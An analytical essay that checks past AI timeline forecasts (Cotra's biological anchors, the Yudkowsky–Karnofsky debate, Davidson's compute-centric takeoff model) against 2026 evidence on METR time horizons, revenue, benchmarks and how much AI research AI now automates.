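Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, has reached about one human work week and is doubling every 3.6 months.

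Estimates of horizons this long are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the example of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and in many cases had only guessed how long a human would need. The November update added longer tasks.

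A single model's horizon also depends on the reliability required and, even more, on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures tdo posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). For software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times METR's figure. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

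This measure differs from the effective horizon length. METR measures what a finished model can do, in hours of human work, while the effective horizon length describes how a model learns, in subjective time per data point. A model trained on short problems may still manage long ones, as a student can learn from short exercises and later write a thesis.

The short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that feedback over seconds or minutes is enough to train transformative AI, with about 10³¹ FLOP. Effective compute has probably not reached that level yet. METR's results don't rule out the anchor, because they measure how long the tasks that models can do take humans, not how long the feedback in training must be. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the two as the same when he reasons that the results rule out the anchor because models can already do tasks that take humans seconds or hours. If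 models that learned largely by predicting the next token can do a week's work, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

As a rough check, the number of data points in Cotra's formula, K × Pᵅ, is about 1.6 × 10¹³ for a model with 3 × 10¹² parameters. If each data point took a 40-hour work week, training would need about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 70,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If each took one token, training would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of ten of the estimate. Better algorithms could explain part of the larger gap, but a 3x improvement each year since 2020 would still leave a factor of about 100. Unless algorithms have improved much faster than that, developers reached week-long tasks with an effective horizon much shorter than a week.

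### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected biological anchors altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is a dialogue with real and imagined forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

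Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the comparison based on computation seems more persuasive only because people know less about how either turns computation into intelligence.

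Karnofsky replied that he would take an anchor based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power for computation, showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's consumption, and was approaching the brain's consumption just as it began to succeed at vision and speech. There would also have to be no better measure, and he thought computation was a better one.

AI has continued to improve with computation, as Karnofsky expected, but models' abilities have not matched those of animals with brains of similar size. In 2020, Cotra thought her framework implied that the best models at the time should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. She estimated that a mouse brain has about 10¹² synapses. A model with 3 × 10¹² parameters is only about three times that size, yet such models can do a week of skilled software work. This supports Yudkowsky's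 view that brain size is a poor guide to how large an AI must be to do the same work. It does not refute the full training formula, because a small model can make up for its size with far more training than any animal receives.

Yudkowsky argued that a calculation based on today's methods was more likely to overestimate the eventual compute requirement than to underestimate it, because researchers look for the way to get a result with the fewest resources, and knowledge accumulates. He did not think that including a parameter for algorithmic progress solved this. By his calculation, if the compute needed halved every two to three years, someone with only the methods of 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its training compute.

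Karnofsky largely accepted the direction of the error. He had already defended the method as a way to bound timelines in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that once developers can afford a brute-force route, someone will probably succeed by that route or a cheaper one, so the cost of the brute-force route is a soft upper bound even if nobody takes it. He also quoted Cotra making much the same argument in her report, though she had treated her result as a rough central estimate because she expected other delays to offset the bias.

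Later measurements support Yudkowsky on this point. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers had at least an eightfold advantage over LSTMs, so twice GPT-2's compute would almost certainly not have been enough. Karnofsky's defence still holds, since progress that takes less compute is compatible with an upper bound. But an upper bound is much less useful to a funder than a central estimate, because it leaves open whether the technology is five years away or thirty.

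The two also disagreed about whether evolution's computation could serve as such a bound. Yudkowsky called a similar estimate of 10⁴³ operations irrelevant, because human researchers work so differently from evolution. Karnofsky agreed that it was a poor median, but thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. One commenter objected that this assumed what Yudkowsky disputed, that human research follows the same path as evolution or a faster one. Karnofsky answered that one process can set a plausible ceiling for another even if the two are very different. His argument is stronger, although a ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too high to be much help in forecasting the next few decades.

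**Would existing methods work?** Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to come from a method that forecasters did not yet know, at least if it arrived as late as 2040. He also guessed, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that the exact GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Neural networks had led AI for almost a decade, and he saw no reason to be confident that a new approach would replace them by 2040.

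So far, Karnofsky's expectation has held up better. Developers still build on large neural networks and have gone far beyond GPT-3. They have also changed the data, added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess about the unchanged recipe.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's median of 2050 because it exactly fitted Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts followed the rule only loosely, and that his own median was 40 years away. He added that if transformative AI arrived around 2060 or sooner, "a few decades" would have been a good forecast for a long time. The match with Platt's law is a reason to check the forecast's inputs, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

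## When capabilities arrived, and how the authors revised their dates

Cotra and her colleagues said little about what AI would be able to do before it became transformative, because her method started from the brain and mainly gave dates for the end point. In her 2022 update, she compared predicting those earlier capabilities to guessing how well a mouse would write code if breeders had selected mice for coding over thousands of years. She did make some claims about particular kinds of work, and she has published yearly predictions since the end of 2024.

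### Work for short-horizon models

In July 2020, Cotra guessed that models trained with quick feedback could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people did. She thought techniques very similar to existing ones would be enough. Her examples included customer service and telemarketing, routine coding, personal assistance (scheduling, emails, shopping), research assistance (copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers) and repetitive factory work that takes dexterity, such as tying knots. She thought such models would probably work, but did not claim that anyone would find them worth training.

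For customer service, she described how a company would train a language model on text from the internet, fine-tune it on transcripts of real calls, let it answer live calls with a person ready to step in, and improve it by reinforcement learning on people's ratings. Apart from the phone calls, this is close to how OpenAI built ChatGPT two years later.

Coding has advanced furthest beyond what Cotra described. In 2020 she thought code-completion tools were slightly useful for routine work. By 2026, according to Redwood Research, AIs could often complete software tasks that would take a person months, provided the results were easy to check. Cotra gives a web browser, a compiler and the port of a very large game as examples in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

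Practical benefits took longer to appear. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra described a METR experiment in which software developers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI. She expected the slowdown to be temporary. That month, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AI agents needed another decade of work. 80,000 Hours reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that two months later he tried newer agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

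Personal assistants came later still. When a reader asked Cotra in 2022 which products she had expected but not seen, she named assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents, which do both, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Research assistance is now routine, and any current chatbot will copy-edit a draft or summarise a paper.

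Robots cannot yet do dexterous factory work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about much of robotics, but Cotra accepts that the thousands of humanoid robots companies now build are not very useful. Lee puts much of the blame on hardware, especially hands that cannot match human touch. Cotra leans towards thinking that software is the larger obstacle.

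Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of work that AI has automated, so her 5% is hard to check. She was right about what the models could do in at least three of the five categories, and probably in customer service too.

She was more doubtful about learning new skills. She estimated what it would cost to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed an effective horizon of one hour, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second:

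3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 2020 prices that was $200 million, which she thought was why nobody had done it. In January 2026 she was still fairly sure that no AI could play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. But models soon improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The leading models scored under 1% in March, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup, according to the test makers' results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Frontier models now use dozens of times more training compute than her estimate, so she was right that the skill would be expensive.

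### The mathematics olympiad

Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 partly because progress on some benchmarks had been "notably faster than what forecasters predicted". A reader replied that this impression came mostly from two of four benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of general knowledge. He said developers had set the records on both with fairly simple techniques and an enormous amount of computation. The point about computation hardly counts against her, since her method assumed that computation would drive progress.

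Forecasters later made the same mistake with the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Around the start of 2022, Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the domain experts at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, although none solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest.

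One event cannot show that 8% was a bad estimate, but the superforecasters' 2.3% is consistent with their spending forecasts, which were also far too low. Cotra made no forecast for the olympiad.

### Her forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey by Sage, a forecasting group, about the coming year. She scored her answers in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and found she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

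Her revenue forecast was much too low. Sage put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) at $4.5 billion at the end of 2024. She predicted $17 billion for December 2025, and the result was $30.5 billion. The starting figure may explain part of the miss, because a friend who looked into it told her the true number was about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that number would have given about $24 billion, which is closer but still too low.

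She noted that people usually do the opposite, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical value. She had also been surprised in the other direction in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, when she counted the slow commercialisation of language models as a reason for longer timelines.

On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of the year.

| Measure | Level in January 2026 | Her median for December | Her 20th to 80th percentiles | Latest result |
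|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, 50% reliability | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About one work week |
| Epoch AI's capability index | 154 | 169 | | 174 |
| Annualised revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | December figures not yet available |

The capability index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median continued the trend. GPT-6 Astra matched that median with a score of 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026.

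She gave up on her software forecast within two months. In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, already half of what she had expected for December. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence she called her January numbers "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

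She also had a reason to expect the growth to speed up. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month-long project splits fairly easily into parts, and a project of several years nearly always does. So agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some planning and others carrying out the parts. She doubted this would fully work, because planning such a project well enough to hand out the parts could itself take months.

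On current figures, she overcorrected. A work week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range but well short of 100. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then and its estimates for long tasks are imprecise.

The January post also listed five tasks that AIs would probably manage by December and five that they probably would not, with about 80% confidence in each. Most, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests, are hard to score because nobody runs them as tests. She was wrong about mathematics, where she had doubted that an AI could write a paper from scratch that a top journal would publish. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's famous 1946 unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

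### From 2050 to the early 2030s

| When | Milestone | Cotra's dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI, which she pictured as doing almost all remote work, especially research | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI, which she now pictured as automating most AI research | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, median about 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| October 2025 | AI that beats the best human experts at every task done remotely | Probably early 2030s |
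| 2026 | AI and robots that could sustain themselves and multiply without people | More likely than not within 10 years |

Her most important reason for the 2022 change was that she came to think AI would only need to automate AI research. She had previously pictured AI automating science in general, with a much larger research workforce then speeding up technology. She now thought that systems produced by automated AI research could soon automate everything else. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems doing AI research made progress ten times faster, it would take only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

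The lower bar also weakened her case for long training horizons, because coding models could do without learning new skills as efficiently as humans do. Developers had vast amounts of code to train on, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and laboratory work behind it. She therefore gave more weight to the idea that scaling up language models to roughly brain size, with feedback on every word, would be enough.

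Her smaller reasons were that deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years and that computation was cheaper than she had assumed. She also expected profitable AI to attract more investment in research than her fixed trends allowed for, and thought AI could do some of that research itself.

Cotra said her 2022 changes came mainly from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", so the revision is mostly a correction to her reasoning and only partly a response to evidence that AI was moving faster than she had forecast. The correction was large by her own estimates. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by (0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or about three.

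Readers found the new numbers uneven, because they implied an almost 4% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year for the following decade. Cotra defended the general shape, arguing that the spending boom could not continue for long without transformative AI, so most of the chance fell within the boom. She was less sure about her earliest date, a 10% chance by about 2026. When a reader questioned it, she said the probability seemed a bit high and that she was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028.

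An easier target partly explains why her dates moved in 2022, but it does not appear to be the main reason for the overall change. In a later online exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave dates that imply a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, compared with roughly 5% and 10% in the 2020 model. The milestone they discussed was weaker than transformative AI, and the reader who made the comparison added about two years to his own median to allow for the difference.

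The 2025 milestone, an AI that beats the best virologist at remote virology and the best programmer at programming, is harder to reach than the 2020 one, which allowed for a transformative model that fell somewhat short of a human overall. She still expects it about two decades before her original median. The self-sufficient AI in her debate with Lee is harder still, because it must also run mines, power stations and chip factories. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

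Outside opinion has moved in the same direction. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Davidson's 8% and Carlsmith's 65%

In 2021 Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, and he said how the number should change if nothing happened. Given no AGI by 2025, Davidson's estimate falls to 4.6%. The version that counts calendar years shows why. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300 and n years have failed, the chance of success within the next k years is

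k ÷ (300 + n + k − 1).

At the end of 2020, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, that gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Five years later, with 69 failures and 11 years to go, it gives 11/379, or 2.9%. Almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left, because five more failures are weak evidence about a project that might have needed centuries.

No current system meets Davidson's strict definition of AGI. Some people think AGI has already arrived, which would make the calculation moot. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, and Cotra rejected his claim in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

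Even so, 4.6% looks far too low. His central case assumed that spending on computation would reach at most $1 billion by 2036, and developers may already have spent that on a single training run. Because his method treats growth in computation as further attempts at AGI, the attempts have come faster than he assumed. More importantly, he left out all evidence of how close the field was. He warned that a prior of this kind is little use when the excluded evidence is strong, and gave the example of forecasting the next iPhone's release date after Apple has announced it. The evidence about AI is now much stronger than anything in his calculation, though not as clear as an announcement.

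Carlsmith gave 65% to the premise that building powerful planning AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. He spent little time on the number and based it on his own judgment and other people's forecasts. Cotra's model gave more than 65% for transformative AI by that year, and the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2038 for the first AGI. In a 2017 survey, AI experts gave from 3% to more than 50% by 2066, depending on how the question was worded.

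Two of the abilities his premise requires, planning and an understanding of power, seem to have arrived. In 2021 he could not tell whether GPT-3 planned anything. Today's agents plainly do, and they can discuss power and its uses about as well as most people. Performance is the remaining obstacle, because he required AI good enough to more or less fully automate tasks such as research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. Models have beaten the best humans to some mathematical results, but they do not yet run whole research projects without people. With more than four decades left, his 65% estimate now looks too low.

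### Growth of 4.3%

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow 20–30% a year if people used it wherever that was profitable. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

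The economy looks much more ordinary. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios. At that rate an economy doubles in about 16 years, compared with two and a half under Cotra's definition. Some of the growth came from building data centres, which is spending on AI rather than output from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew only 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate near the bottom of the range for the past two years.

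Ordinary growth figures don't rule out that AI is already transformative in Cotra's sense, because her definition depends on how AI would affect growth if people used it fully, and they plainly do not. Adoption can be slow. Six years ago Lee saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they are still rare. Firms may also take years to reorganise around software that can do a week of skilled work, and there may not be enough chips to run it wherever it would be profitable.

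Slow adoption explains little at the AI companies themselves, which get the newest models first, know how to use them and have strong reason to replace expensive staff. Yet in January 2026 Cotra thought that if one of these companies dismissed all its technical staff and left the work to AI, progress would basically stop. In 2020 she had said that a model could raise growth tenfold either by replacing people across a wide range of jobs or by speeding up research on some other transformative technology by much more than ten times. AI that still needs human researchers to make progress in AI probably cannot do either.

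Physical work is a further obstacle. Lee points out that people still have to log forests, repair telephone lines and crawl under buildings, and that even where a robot can do 99% of a job, someone must be there for the rest. Cotra answers that such bottlenecks might hold growth below some extreme peak, but give no reason to expect a limit of 2% or even 10%. That may well be true of future AI that can also operate good robots, but it doesn't apply to today's models. Her condition is therefore very probably still unmet, and would be even if every firm used AI wherever it was profitable.

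Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen after that, with predictions for AGI's effect ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to a peak of more than 1,000%. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that sceptics of explosive growth rely on the past 100 to 150 years, when electricity, television and computers all arrived and growth in the richest countries stayed near 2%. Those who expect explosive growth look back 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year or less. They attribute the rise to a loop in which more people found more ideas, which in turn supported more people. AI and robots that could build more of themselves would restart that loop, but robots are a long way from doing so because they cannot yet do ordinary factory work.

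## Takeoff: how fast AI was expected to speed up its own development

People do most AI research at a computer, so AI could begin to speed up its own development long before robots can do factory work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled this feedback to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. He kept Cotra's idea that enough effective compute produces such AI, but replaced her fixed growth curves with ones that respond to spending and research. Epoch AI coded the public version, introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets anyone change the inputs.

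The model repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the money spent on the largest training run by FLOP per dollar and by the quality of algorithms, which gives the run's effective compute.
2. Convert that effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
3. Let AI take over those tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms.
4. Work out how much faster chips and algorithms now improve, and how much more a larger economy can spend on training.

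### What counts as automatable

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that takes place in the brain. Even plumbing includes cognitive tasks, such as working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the software and workflow would be profitable, and if an organisation that made this a priority could make the changes within a year. It can readily automate the task if there are also enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. Both can be true before anyone has adopted the AI.

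Davidson admits that starting at 20% of tasks is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

### The effective compute gap

Davidson's central estimate was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much was possible.

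His evidence was weak and conflicting. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that getting from 20% to 100% might take two more improvements of that size, or five orders of magnitude more compute. Human brain sizes suggest about two orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute. But that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, when AI may be far better at some tasks than others. If training on short problems were enough for the first 20% and the rest needed feedback over months, the gap in training compute would be more than five orders of magnitude.

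Partial automation is also awkward, because firms organise most jobs around one person who knows the whole context. AI that can easily take over a fifth of the work may therefore arrive only slightly before AI that can take over all of it, which would narrow the gap.

He set the requirement for all tasks at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The model's code fills in the other levels with a formula based on the size of the gap:

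| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The very easiest | 10³⁰ |
| 6% | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

AI's current position on this scale depends almost entirely on how fast algorithms have improved. If they have become 3x more efficient each year since 2020, GPT-6 Astra used about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute, which is not quite enough for the easiest tasks. If they have improved 10x a year, it used about 10³³ FLOP, enough for nearly 40% of tasks. The 3x result is plainly wrong, since models already do a good deal of paid work, and the 10x result looks much too high.

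### Research, bottlenecks and wake-up

Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, compared with the 1.25 doublings he used for algorithms. Spending on chip research had been growing slowly, so he saw plenty of room for it to speed up, but the cumulative total would respond with a delay. If growth in annual spending suddenly jumped from 5% to 17% a year, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach even 10% growth a year.

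The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much its help is worth. When AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI then does its own tasks in unlimited quantities, the human tasks hold everything back, and the most that output can rise is

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

The parameter ρ is negative and describes how badly one task substitutes for another. More negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. At Davidson's central value of −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating a fifth of tasks raises output by 1.25x to 2x, and automating half raises it by 2x to 8x. The same formula applies to research.

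Equipment also limits the gains from AGI. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up research on chips about 100 times. Research on algorithms is limited by the computing power available for experiments.

In the model, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. World spending on chips then doubles every three years, and the share of chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Annual growth rises from about 4% to 17% for chip research and from 20% to 25% for research on algorithms.

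### Three years, and 2043

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple version, with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing research | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The first three rows use a gap of four orders of magnitude. The simulations draw each input at random from a range. Their median gap is only 3.3 orders of magnitude, because the gap can't be large when the requirement for AGI is low. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff further.

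A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than 10 months, and a tenth last more than 12½ years. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks is 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029. That median is ten years earlier than in Cotra's model, even though Davidson raised her distribution of requirements tenfold to allow for AGI being a harder target. He attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help with research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending.

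He also assumed that developers could make up for a smaller training run by giving the model longer to think, which Cotra's model did not allow. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He expected this to reduce the training needed by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and bring AGI forward by about five years. Reasoning models have since shown he was right to include it, although in the one comparison Epoch AI made between two Claude models, longer thinking was worth only about 3x.

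Davidson expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task) less than a year after AGI. He illustrated why with an example in which 20,000 researchers take two years, or 40,000 years of work in total, to double the efficiency of algorithms. If a doubling is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, it takes 4 million years of work. A company that trained AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months could use a tenth of the same computers to run about 100 million copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. Working in parallel, the copies would need about two weeks for the doubling, though Davidson allowed about a month. The conclusion depends on the copies not having to wait for experiments.

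### Investment did not wait for automation

Davidson's central scenario put wake-up, when investment in AI surges, around 2034. The investment boom instead followed ChatGPT, released two months before his report. By his rule of thumb, automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.5 billion at the end of 2025, yet a few cloud companies are spending nearly $700 billion on AI construction this year. AI could probably automate more than firms have used it for, but investors clearly acted on what they expected it to do. Davidson had mentioned impressive demonstrations as a possible trigger for wake-up, although his model uses only the 6% threshold.

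Investment has also grown faster than Davidson assumed for the period after wake-up. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024 and performance per dollar about 1.5x, so spending on them must have grown about 1.7x a year. Davidson assumed 1.26x. However, his figure covers chips of all kinds, and AI chips have been taking a growing share of that market.

The largest training run has not kept up. Its known cost is roughly a thousandth of what the cloud companies are spending on construction in a year. Davidson expected the largest run to use about a tenth of the world's AI computation within a few years of wake-up. The largest run could therefore still grow a lot very suddenly. In his simulations, most takeoffs shorter than a year happen this way, when the gap is small and a developer can cross much of it by giving one run a larger share of existing chips.

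### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

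Usage then grew even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

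In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI has automated. In September, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. In the other 54% of tasks, the agents failed or needed a person's help. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In the six months before the September report, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and the classifier makes mistakes.

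Google DeepMind measured its overall progress and found no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and Google attributed one model's above-trend score to more computation and investment in its organisation.

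A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark and the October finding could both be true. In Davidson's model, each improvement to algorithms is harder to find than the last, so research effort has to keep growing just to hold progress steady, and AI may be supplying some of that growth. But an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence about any speed-up than the October finding, which came from measurements.

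### From completed tasks to faster progress

Davidson's model calculates the amount of research done from the share of tasks automated, and then the speed of progress from the amount of research, using formulas he chose in advance. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 measures each of these quantities separately.

| Measurement or estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated tasks of two to four hours | 46% completed unaided |
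| METR's later experiment | Software developers' speed | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Speed of coding | 4x (average answer) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | Speed of coding at AI companies | 2x |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2026 | All human work on AI research | 1.7x |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Overall AI progress | No significant speed-up |

METR's first experiment found that AI slowed developers down. METR thought its later result underestimated the speedup from AI, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The Anthropic survey probably overestimates the speedup, since it relies on employees' impressions of how much their own company's product helps them.

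If AI had automated 46% of research, Davidson's formula would give at least 1.85x as much research from the same people. Greenblatt's 1.7x is not far below that, but it counts labour, which is only one of the things research needs. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally and ρ is −0.5, 1.7x as much labour with no extra computation produces only about 1.3x as much research, and even unlimited labour produces no more than 4x. OpenAI similarly warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its figures on agents, because the hardest tasks to automate and the supply of computation would hold it back.

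The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the coding speed-up to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. He later estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1x doubled every five months, and that a 20x speed-up would mark the Automated Coder's arrival. At that rate, the part above 1x would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

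The answer depends heavily on the starting point. The same method gives 33 months with METR's 1.2x and 13 months with the Anthropic survey's 4x. In November the group shortened its dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work. The main evidence it gives is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Google DeepMind's result is a good reason to doubt that such a speed-up has spread to every leading developer.

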